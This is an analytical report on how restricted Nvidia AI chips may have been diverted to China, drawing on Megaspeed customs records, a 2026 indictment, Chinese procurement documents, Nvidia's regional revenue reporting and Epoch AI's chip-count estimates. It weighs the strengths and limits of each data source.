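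The New York Times used ImportGenius to look up the purchases and found Malaysian import records for Speedmatrix, a subsidiary that Megaspeed set up in early 2024 (reprinted in ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, 2025). Large shipments began that summer. Megaspeed bought about $1 billion of Nvidia technology in three months and roughly another billion over the next nine. A search for "Megaspeed" alone could have missed these purchases, so the method also depends on company registers that link subsidiaries to their owners.

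The records also show that the main seller was Aivres, a California company. WireScreen, a firm that compiles corporate records, lists Aivres as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company. American firms need a special licence to supply Inspur with controlled technology, but legal experts told the Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it is based in the United States. The national statistics don't show the link between Aivres and Inspur.

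Bloomberg found more imports using records from a different vendor, Big Trade Data, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). These Malaysian and Indonesian records showed that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of goods, including 136,000 GPUs, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. More than half of the GPUs were Blackwells. Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect.

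Heim's guess that buyers were hurrying to beat the rule looks right for at least one large customer. If Megaspeed spent more than half of the $4.6 billion in those six weeks, it spent over $2.3 billion. Taiwan's GPU exports to Malaysia totaled $2.74 billion in April. Some of Megaspeed's hardware went to Indonesia, and some may not have come from Taiwan, but the company could explain a good part of the surge.

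The two investigations are hard to reconcile. According to the Times, Megaspeed bought about $1 billion of hardware in the nine months to roughly mid-2025, while Bloomberg's figures imply more than twice that in six weeks. Some of the difference may come from Indonesian imports or from deliveries that arrived after the Times finished counting. If these don't account for the gap, one data vendor was missing a large share of the shipments. It is safer to treat a total from a single database as a minimum.

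Later reports gave larger figures. Megaspeed's records list $13.3 billion of contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026), but the records don't show that the hardware reached China. Contracts can exceed imports for ordinary reasons. Some orders may never have been delivered, and the same servers could be counted once when Megaspeed bought them and again when it sold or leased them.

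Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* relays a stronger but unproven claim by the news site The Information. It says that Alice Huang helped move 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, through a network of companies around a firm called Shanghai Century Litong. That would mean more than 120,000 H100s and H200s, but fewer than 68,000 of the 136,000 GPUs in Megaspeed's customs records were not Blackwells. If the claim is true, at least 52,000 of the chips must have entered Southeast Asia under other companies' names or taken another route.

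### Why Nvidia's staff saw fewer chips

Bloomberg compared the customs count with what Nvidia's staff had seen on visits to Megaspeed's data centres. More than half of the 136,000 GPUs in the customs count were Blackwells, or over 68,000. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand, according to inventory details shared with US officials. That leaves 60,000 or more Blackwells unaccounted for.

Many of the GPUs missing from the data centres may have been in storage. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official wouldn't say whether the number in storage matched the number missing. A company rushing to buy before a deadline could easily end up with more servers than it can plug in. If every eight GPUs drew 10 kilowatts, Megaspeed would have needed 170 megawatts to run 136,000 of them,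 before cooling, and Blackwells draw more than 10 kilowatts for eight.

Storing this many chips would be very expensive, though. At $50,000 each, 60,000 Blackwells are worth $3 billion. If they lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them in boxes for six months wastes $300 million. Megaspeed might have accepted that loss for a while if its buildings weren't ready, but it had a strong reason to install, lease or sell the chips.

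Some of the missing chips may have arrived after the visits. Megaspeed received another batch of Blackwells in November 2025. Bloomberg found that $787 million of hardware came in after the date when Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At $50,000 each, that is at most about 16,000 Blackwells. Most of Megaspeed's other Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg published its story, so late deliveries can't explain most of the gap.

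Nvidia may also have missed some sites. The data centres it described to Washington differed from those in Megaspeed's public account. Servers could have been at a location that Nvidia's staff didn't visit, or in a building run by a customer, and they could have been there legally. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling banned* says that US officials had also noticed a mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of its disclosed data centres.

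One possible unvisited site is in China. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a Mandarin presentation that mentioned a very large cluster of Nvidia chips in "a specific area". Investigators later found a Chinese company that used the same branding and advertised jobs working on restricted Nvidia GPUs near a Shanghai site. This is suspicious, but it doesn't explain the gap, because most of the Blackwells arrived in 2025 and can't have been part of a cluster that already existed in 2024.

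The customs count could be too high. If half of the 136,000 GPUs were Blackwells at $50,000 each and half were H100s at a fairly low $25,000, they would have cost $5.1 billion, even without the rest of the servers. That is more than the $4.6 billion declared, which would buy about 123,000 GPUs at those prices. Megaspeed may have bought cheaper models or declared low values, but counting errors are also plausible. Each Blackwell chip joins two processors, so an importer could list it as one or two. A server that entered Malaysia and moved on to Indonesia could also appear in both countries' import records. If the extra chips were Blackwells, an overcount of 13,000 would narrow the gap but not close it.

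The remaining explanation is diversion to China. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of it, according to Thairath Online, and Malaysia's trade ministry said the same of violations. In December 2025, the argument for diversion rested on the weakness of the other explanations, Megaspeed's Chinese connections and the high price of banned chips in China. These were enough to justify an investigation but didn't prove that any chips had entered China.

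### What Nvidia and Megaspeed replied

Nvidia's statements became slightly more cautious over time. In October 2025 it told the Times that a visit that week had found "no evidence of diversion" and that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud". That description fits a few thousand Blackwells in data centres much better than $4.6 billion of imports. In mid-November Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs were where they were supposed to be. A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again.

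*Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that US investigators, who had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June. The $787 million of later imports suggests that a ban by the chipmaker takes effect slowly, if its partners observe it at all. It doesn't prove that Nvidia ignored its own list, because server builders and distributors make most of the sales, and one of them could have delivered an earlier order or sold from stock.

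Nvidia has an interest in the result of its own inspections. *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with the woman who formerly led Megaspeed. According to Kagi News, Attorney General Todd Blanche said prosecutors had found no evidence that Nvidia or Huang committed a crime.

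CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that US officials made their own check at Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025, together with local law enforcement. Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia and Indonesia, so a visit to Singapore could have covered its paperwork and staff but not most of its servers.

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing throughout. In November 2026 it announced an internal investigation, said that Alice Huang had left in August 2025, and called the reports about its business "not supported by verifiable evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. A list of serial numbers, matched against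 the sellers' records by someone independent of both companies, would nearly settle the question.

### The indictment of December 2026

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment that ties Megaspeed to smuggling. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shuwei Shao, Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China, "including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers". Prosecutors had charged Liaw and Chang in March, and the new indictment added Shao. The Associated Press called the indictment the administration's most definitive allegation to date about Megaspeed's role.

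The Standard's *US indicts Megaspeed intermediary in Chinese Nvidia chip scam* reports an allegation that the conspirators passed US inspections with "dummy" servers, replicas of machines they had already shipped to China. This bears directly on Nvidia's visits, although no one has alleged that Megaspeed's own data centres contained replicas. If the method worked on US inspectors, counting racks isn't enough, and an inspector needs to open servers or run software on them.

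*US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the men as Liaw, who co-founded an American server manufacturer; Chang, who ran its office in Taiwan; and Shao, a Chinese citizen who allegedly coordinated purchases and shipments for Megaspeed. The servers, worth about $2.5 billion, contained B200 and H200 chips. Prosecutors say the group bought them through a pass-through company and a network of brokers to hide that the real customers were in China.

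No court has yet tested any of this. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. A fourth man, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October. His plea covers his own conduct and doesn't establish what Megaspeed did. Neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia is a defendant.

The $2.5 billion in the indictment probably matches the gap in the customs count only by coincidence. At about $42,000 per GPU, it would buy 60,000 GPUs, almost exactly the number of Blackwells that Nvidia's teams didn't see. But the $2.5 billion covers other customers as well as Megaspeed, and some of the chips were H200s. The defendants also allegedly bought from Liaw's company, while the Malaysian records that the Times obtained show Megaspeed buying mostly from Aivres. And if the pass-through company was the declared buyer, the servers may never have appeared in customs records under Megaspeed's name. The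 alleged smuggling could therefore be partly or wholly separate from the 136,000 GPUs.

The amounts in the Megaspeed case measure different things and can't be added together:

| Amount | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Imports by the Malaysian subsidiary, mid-2024 to about mid-2025 | Malaysian records from ImportGenius |
| At least $4.6 billion | Imports to Malaysia and Indonesia, 2023 to November 2025 | Customs records from Big Trade Data |
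| $787 million | Imports after Nvidia's cut-off; may overlap with the $4.6 billion | Bloomberg, relayed by Stanciuc |
| $13.3 billion | Contracts for Nvidia hardware | Megaspeed's own records |
| $2.5 billion | Servers allegedly bound for China, for several customers | Indictment, not yet tried |

### Smaller shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia

The Megaspeed investigations followed a company with very large, openly declared imports. C4ADS looked for restricted chips on the last leg, from a third country to Hong Kong or mainland China. In September 2026 it reported 50 shipments worth $13.4 million in total. The average was $268,000, about the price of one eight-chip H100 server. At $34,000 per GPU, the 50 shipments would contain roughly 400 GPUs.

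The analyst first searches the description field for the names of restricted chips and of server models that contain them, since an exporter may name only the server. Customs codes, prices and weights help remove false matches, such as a spare fan for an H100 server. The analyst then looks for exports by each importer. Company registers can then link the recipient to its owners.

C4ADS described one such find when it worked with The New York Times in 2024. A Vietnamese company appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan, and the servers' records mentioned restricted Nvidia chips. The same company had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. This is better evidence of diversion than anything in Megaspeed's customs records, because it includes the export to China. Serial numbers would make it stronger, since the hardware sent to Beijing may not be the same servers that came from Taiwan.

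C4ADS found these shipments in customs records from Vietnam, India and Malaysia, three countries whose records are for sale. The findings therefore don't show that smugglers prefer these countries to Singapore or Thailand.

### Purchase records inside China

Chinese public bodies publish tenders and contracts for much of what they buy, including computers. These documents come from the destination, so they can reveal a restricted chip in China even if every customs record along its route was false. For the 2024 investigation, C4ADS reviewed over 100,000 such documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. Some were on the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for American technology, and others were large universities or laboratories.

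C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* repeated the exercise for contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s, for example. The chips were often one line in a large order for many products, and the sellers were often regional firms that Nvidia had not authorised.

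Some of these chips may have entered China legally. Nvidia could sell the A100 there until 2022 and the A800 until October 2023, so a contract from 2025 could be for old stock or a second-hand card. Not all of the examples are completed chip purchases. Shanghai Maritime University had asked for two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract, and Peking University's health science centre had ordered a network switch. A contract for a B200 would be much stronger evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia has never been able to sell that chip freely to China.

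Loan documents can also be evidence that hardware is in China. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) describes Chinese filings in which a rack of 72 Blackwell chips serves as security for a $14 million loan in Shanghai. Another record lists a Blackwell server at the same facility. The Taiwanese builder Gigabyte says it shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export licence. Both accounts could be true if someone moved the racks afterwards, in which case Gigabyte's shipping papers would be accurate but wouldn't show where the racks are now. The borrower could also have described a rack it didn't have. An inspection in Shanghai would show whether the rack is there.

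### Why the totals are so small

The 50 shipments and 56 purchased chips that C4ADS found total about 450 GPUs. The Times cites experts who think smugglers may have moved hundreds of thousands. Even if the true number were only 100,000, C4ADS would have found less than 0.5% of them.

The search method explains much of the difference. C4ADS counted only chips that a document explicitly mentioned, and careful smugglers have no reason to name the H100 in the paperwork for a shipment to Hong Kong. Its recent procurement search covered six and a half months of purchases by universities and research institutes, which buy a few chips at a time. Private internet and AI firms, the companies most likely to want thousands, don't have to publish their purchases. If the December indictment is right, a single scheme moved servers worth nearly 190 times as much as C4ADS's 50 shipments.

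The C4ADS totals are good evidence that restricted chips reach China by these routes, but they are a very poor basis for estimating how many. Scaling them up to a national total would require knowing what share of smugglers describe their goods honestly, which nobody knows.

### How shipment records mislead

Vague descriptions are the most obvious reason customs records fail to identify AI chips. Many countries accept "server" or "computer parts" as a description, and either can refer to a $5,000 office machine or a $270,000 AI server. Checking price and weight helps only partly, because other expensive electronics have similar prices and weights.

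False declarations are harder to correct, because a trader who lies about the goods can also lie about the value and recipient. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed and Alice Huang since February 2025 over possible false declarations connected to server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron. If the suspicions are correct, some of the paperwork behind the Megaspeed case, the best documented in the field, may be unreliable.

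Duplicate records inflate the total. A vendor may buy overlapping files from two sources, or list both the original and the corrected version of one declaration. But deleting every repeated entry can remove real shipments, because a data centre may receive two identical ones on the same day. An analyst can compare a country's shipment records with its published monthly total for the same product. If the records add up to more than the total, some are duplicates or have the wrong value. If they add up to much less, the vendor is missing data.

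The countries missing from the databases affect conclusions about routes as well as totals. If smugglers moved their business from Malaysia to Singapore, the databases would show a decline in suspicious shipments, which an official could mistake for successful enforcement.

Records can also disappear once governments or traders know that people are watching. In 2022 India made it an offence to publish the details of individual customs entries without legal authority, though C4ADS's later Indian findings suggest that some records still circulate. Traders can hide their shipments by setting up a new company or writing a vaguer description of the goods. Megaspeed's imports were still visible in November 2025, a month after the Times had named its Malaysian subsidiary and the database that listed it, but smugglers who read the article had reason to make their own shipments harder to find.

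## Chipmakers' revenue by region and the sales estimates built on it

Customs databases miss every shipment that passes only through countries that keep their records private, whereas a chipmaker's audited accounts cover every chip it sold. Nvidia also reports its revenue by country. Until late 2025 it assigned sales to the country where the customer was billed, and since then it has used the country where the customer has its head office. Neither method shows where the chips are, although people looking for smuggled chips have often read the figures that way.

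### What the accounting rules require

Under the accounting standard ASC 280, American companies must report revenue from their home country, from all foreign countries together, and from any single foreign country whose share is material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. The standard sets no percentage for what counts as material. Companies can choose how to assign sales to countries, as long as they state their method. They must also disclose when one customer brings in 10% or more of revenue, but they don't have to name the customer.

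These rules exist to warn investors that, for example, a tariff or a recession in one country could hurt sales. Nobody designed them to locate goods, and the three obvious ways of assigning a sale can give three different answers. Here are some invented examples:

| Sale | Billing address | Shipping address | Customer's headquarters | Where the chips end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company buys through its Singapore office | Singapore | A server plant in Mexico | United States | Ohio |
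| A Taiwanese server builder fills an order from Johor | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan | Malaysia |
| A Chinese laptop maker's Singapore arm buys gaming chips | Singapore | A factory in China | China | Shops in Europe |

The shipping address is often a factory that will put the chip in a server and send it on, so it may not show where the chip ends up. All three methods also cover only Nvidia's own sale, not later ones.

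### Nvidia's change of method

Nvidia assigned revenue to regions by customers' billing addresses until its *Form 10-Q*, a quarterly report to American regulators, for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on 26 October 2025. (Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January of the year they are named after.) In its next annual report, Nvidia said that using customers' headquarters gave "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". It also recalculated the two previous years, so figures for fiscal 2025 are available by both methods.

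| Revenue, $ billion | Fiscal 2025, by billing | Fiscal 2025, by headquarters | Fiscal 2026, by headquarters | Quarter to 26 July 2026, by headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | 149.6 | 60.1 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | no line | no line | no line |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 27.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
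| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 215.9 | 96.2 |

The two fiscal 2025 columns cover the same sales. Compared with the first, the second shows $27.2 billion less for "Singapore" and "Other" combined, and $16.2 billion more for the United States, $7.9 billion more for China and $3.0 billion more for Taiwan.

The gap between the two versions of the Chinese figure equals what Chinese companies paid on bills sent abroad, minus what foreign companies paid on bills sent to China. Nvidia must therefore have billed Chinese companies at least $7.9 billion outside China and Hong Kong. This could be ordinary business, since Lenovo, for example, is a Chinese company that sells laptops and servers all over the world. But some of the money could have come from the overseas arms of Chinese internet companies, which needed American licences for the best chips, and the tables don't show which products the companies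 bought.

*SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) reports that, according to The New York Times, Nvidia made the change after the newspaper's October 2025 story on Megaspeed. In November 2026 several news outlets reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, was examining Nvidia's accounting. Nobody has shown that the examination is connected to the change. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reports that it is unclear whether the SEC is looking at the regional figures, and one of the Times's sources said that the inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to charges.

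Grouping revenue by headquarters is defensible for investors, who care which companies are buying. But Nvidia evidently had both sets of figures, and outsiders would have learned more from seeing them side by side than from either alone. The $7.9 billion is visible only because figures for one year are available in both versions.

### Was Singapore's share a sign of smuggling?

Singapore's share of Nvidia's billings rose from about 8% in fiscal 2023 to 18% in fiscal 2025, or from $2.3 billion to $23.7 billion. Singapore has far too few data centres to use that many chips. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model in January 2025, many people suspected that it had used smuggled chips, and Singapore looked like the likely route. A month later, the arrests over $390 million of servers made this suspicion more plausible.

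Nvidia's explanation was that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing. A note in its fiscal 2025 annual report said that its products were "almost always shipped elsewhere" and that shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of total revenue. That is less than $2.6 billion. Even if every one of those shipments had a Singapore invoice, at most

2.6 ÷ 23.7 = 11%

of the goods billed to Singapore went there. Singapore's government gave a lower figure, under 1% of Nvidia's revenue, which would make it at most about 5.5%.

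This addresses the suspicion that the chips were in Singapore, but not the suspicion that smugglers were buying them through companies there. Goods that a smuggler buys through a Singapore company and sends straight to Malaysia would also be "shipped elsewhere". The buyers' identities matter more. In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that over 99% of its revenue from H100s, H200s and Blackwells billed to Singapore came from orders by customers based in the United States. It made a similar statement in August, when Singapore's share of its revenue had reached 22%, or roughly $10 billion in a quarter. The remainder would be at most about $100 million, enough for about 3,000 GPUs at $34,000 each.

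Nvidia's two versions of its fiscal 2025 revenue by region allow a partial check. If nearly all of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore had come from American companies, US revenue should have risen by about that much when Nvidia switched to reporting by customers' headquarters, but it rose by only $16.2 billion. The gap could have innocent explanations. The 99% figure covers only certain chips and a later period, while the $23.7 billion also includes gaming cards and the H20, which Chinese companies could legally buy. Some foreign companies are also billed in the United States, and moving them out of the US total would offset part of the rise. The check therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Nvidia's statement, but it suggests that Singapore's billings included substantial sales to customers other than American cloud companies.

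A bigger weakness of the 99% figure is that a "US-based customer" can be a server builder. If an American builder buys chips from Nvidia, has the bill sent to its Singapore office, and sells the finished servers to a trader who smuggles them to Shenzhen, Nvidia would correctly count the order as American. US prosecutors allege something close to this in the case they opened in March 2026, which involves about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer. If Nvidia is right about who its direct customers are, the figure rules out large-scale smuggling by those in Singapore, but not by the buyers they sell to.

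The same reasoning also undermines the original suspicion. Smuggling raises Singapore's share only if Nvidia bills the smugglers, or the builders who supply them, in Singapore. Megaspeed is the largest Singapore buyer that journalists have investigated, and its main supplier was Aivres, in California. Nvidia may well have billed Aivres in California, in which case those sales were not counted in its Singapore revenue. The $390 million in the Singapore prosecution is only 1.6% of the $23.7 billion, and the suspects' companies may not have bought anything directly from Nvidia.

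Singapore's share of revenue was very weak evidence of smuggling, because it would have been high without any smuggling, and large-scale smuggling could have happened without raising it. Investigators therefore lost less than they might think when the Singapore line disappeared from the revenue figures. The suspicion that chips were being smuggled through Singapore was reasonable, but it should have rested on the arrests and the shipment records.

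### How the headquarters figures mislead

The newer method can also mislead. In its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) specifies that it uses the headquarters of *direct* customers, which include distributors and server builders as well as cloud companies. Taiwan's $42.3 billion in fiscal 2026 therefore came mostly from server builders such as Quanta. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. If nearly all of the $42.3 billion was data-centre revenue, about $32 billion was for American and European customers and $10 billion was for everyone else, including buyers in Southeast Asia. Even this adjusted figure reflects where the end customers are based, so an American cloud company's servers in Johor would count as American.

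The regional figures can also change a lot even if the chips go to the same places. Between the quarter ending in April 2026 and the quarter ending in July, Nvidia's revenue from Taiwanese customers rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while its revenue from American customers fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. American demand probably hadn't weakened, because Nvidia separately reported a 13% rise in sales to the largest cloud and internet companies, most of which are American. More likely, some of these companies started letting Taiwanese builders buy the chips for them.

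Nvidia's $7.9 billion of revenue from China in the July quarter doesn't prove that advanced chips were flowing into the country. It includes at least $0.7 billion of data-centre products, and probably much more, because everything Nvidia sold outside data centres worldwide came to only $7.2 billion. But during this period a US official told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China. In August Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, and it repeated the assumption in November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The company seems to define "China" by where the chips are going in its forecasts, but by who is buying in its regional table. Much of the $7.9 billion could be networking equipment, or chips that Chinese-owned server builders bought for customers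 in other countries.

Nvidia also doesn't explain in its note which headquarters counts for a Chinese-owned company abroad. Aivres, for example, is in California, but its parent, Inspur, is in China. Billions of dollars could move between the two lines depending on which headquarters Nvidia uses.

The 10% rule on large customers occasionally helps show where a buyer is based. In fiscal 2026, one unnamed direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, or about $47.5 billion. That is more than all the revenue Nvidia reported for Taiwan, so the customer must have its headquarters in the United States, but the location of its data centres is unknown.

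### From revenue to chips

Revenue is much better at showing how many chips exist. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes estimates of AI chip sales and explains in detail how it makes them. For Nvidia it starts with data-centre revenue and removes networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect chips. What remains is compute revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of it comes from hardware, with the rest from software and cloud services. It then splits the hardware revenue by type of chip, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors each quarter, and divides by price:

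number of chips = compute revenue × share from that chip ÷ average price.

The quarter from late January to late April 2025 is a useful example because Nvidia revealed a lot about it. Compute revenue was $34.2 billion. Taking off 3% for software and cloud services leaves $33.2 billion. Nvidia said it sold $4.6 billion of H20s and that Blackwells made up nearly 70% of compute revenue, which is about $23.2 billion of the $33.2 billion. The remaining $5.4 billion must be mainly H100s and H200s.

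Epoch AI gives each chip a price range, based on news reports, analysts' estimates and the cost of parts. The central estimates below use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the low and high prices. The last column gives H100 equivalents (H100e), counting each Blackwell as 2.3 and each H20 as 0.15.

| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Number of chips (range) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
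| Blackwell | $23.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 620,000 (550,000–700,000) | 1.43 million |
| H100 and H200 | $5.4 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 210,000 (180,000–245,000) | 0.21 million |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 400,000 (350,000–460,000) | 0.06 million |
| Total | $33.2 billion | | 1.2 million (1.1–1.4 million) | 1.7 million (1.5–1.9 million) |

The H20s were a third of the chips but less than 4% of the computing power, so a headline about the number of chips going to China could easily mislead readers.

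The ranges for the total assume that all the prices are at their low ends or all are at their high ends. If the prices vary independently, some errors cancel and the total is more likely to fall between about 1.15 and 1.34 million. Epoch AI accounts for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for inputs such as price and revenue share from their ranges and calculates the number of chips each time to see how much the answer varies. However, some errors affect every chip in the same direction. For instance, Nvidia sells part of its output as complete servers, so its revenue includes other parts, and misjudging their value would distort all the prices together.

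The split between chips affects the total less than it affects the number of each type. If Blackwells were 65% of revenue instead of 70%, the number of H100s and H200s would rise by about 30%, but the total would rise by only about 2%.

### Checking the estimates

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided an unusually direct check. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwells, leaving out China. (He actually said 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting the two processors in each one separately.)

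| Chips shipped by October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The total matches very well, partly because two larger errors cancel. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to the older chips or set its Blackwell prices slightly too high. If price is the whole explanation, the average Blackwell sold for about $31,500, which is below the range in the worked example, so that range is too narrow. The check on the H100 and H200 is not fully independent, because Epoch AI considered Huang's figures when it set those chips' prices for 2024 and 2025. Huang's figures are also round numbers. He put revenue from the older chips at $100 billion, while Epoch AI's model gives about $126 billion.

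A smaller company offers a cleaner test. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips listed in Shanghai, publishes the number of units it makes and sells, which Nvidia doesn't. After removing small chips for other devices, Epoch AI calculates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, in 2025, for 6.48 billion yuan. Press reports put the chip's market price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. Someone who had only the revenue and the middle of that range would have estimated

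6.48 billion ÷ 70,000 ≈ 93,000 chips,

which is 16% too low. The actual average was just under 59,000 yuan, presumably because the biggest customers got discounts. This is about the same size as the Blackwell error and in the same direction. Two cases aren't many, but prices in the press often come from small buyers, so estimates that rely on them probably tend to undercount.

The Nvidia calculation became harder in 2026. In the quarter to April, Nvidia changed its table of revenue by market, which now divides data-centre revenue by type of customer and no longer separates compute from networking. Before the change, Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* reported that compute made up $43.0 billion of the $51.2 billion of data-centre revenue, or 84%, in the quarter to October 2025. A year later, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. If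 compute's share stayed between 82% and 89%, as in each of the last three fiscal years, compute revenue was $88 billion to $96 billion. That range adds an error of about 4% in either direction to any error in the estimated price. The quarter also included the first sales of a new generation, Vera Rubin, whose price is less certain than Blackwell's.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google keeps most of its TPUs and rents out time on them, so its accounts don't include TPU sales figures. Epoch AI instead uses the revenue of Google's supplier, Broadcom, an American company that turns Google's design into a finished chip and orders the processors from TSMC. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of revenue from AI chips and networking in its fiscal 2024, and its executives have said that custom AI chips make up 65% to 70% of that, or about $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main buyer,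 spent about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

A chip with only one buyer has no market price, so Epoch AI estimates one from the chip's production costs. It adds up the costs of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the price as gross profit, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. The method gives about $2,700 for the small v5e and $6,000 for the larger v5p. At those prices, $7.25 billion would buy Google 2.7 million v5es or 1.2 million v5ps. The estimated number of chips therefore depends heavily on the mix of the two, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate that mix.

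Epoch AI first estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from data centres. It used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate how many were at two large sites, guessed what share of all Trainium2s those sites held, and arrived at a total of 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon said that it had "landed" just over 1.4 million. Epoch AI's estimate was about 1.8 times that figure, a much larger error than in any of the revenue-based estimates. Amazon's figure is somewhat ambiguous, since "landed" could mean delivered or running, but Epoch AI now uses it as the main evidence.

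AMD sells its AI chips openly but usually reports their revenue together with that of ordinary server processors. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate the AI chips' share from AMD's occasional statements, such as one that the chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.

### Huawei's output

Huawei makes the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend 910B and 910C. It discloses too little for a calculation from revenue, so Epoch AI compares outside estimates of the number of chips, and for 2025 these disagree widely:

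| Source of estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bernstein, a broker | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 for all Ascends | |
| Epoch AI's choice | about 200,000 | about 600,000 |

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate for the 910C because SemiAnalysis's work is much more detailed than the others'. Epoch AI converts the figures it chose to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range looks too narrow. The same conversion would give about 390,000 H100e for Bernstein's numbers, and less than 160,000 for the Commerce Department's even if every chip were a 910C. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, whereas Huawei also used processors from TSMC and imported memory. Still, the published range mostly reflects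 uncertainty about the chips' speed and small variations in their number, and doesn't allow for the possibility that SemiAnalysis is wrong.

### A good total and a poor map

Epoch AI estimates that the companies it tracks sold AI chips equivalent to more than 10 million H100s in 2025, and that other designers probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The Nvidia estimate is the most reliable because it starts from audited revenue and closely matches the shipments Nvidia reports. No customs database covers nearly as much. However, the total measures sales, and a chip can sit in a warehouse for months after Nvidia has booked the revenue.

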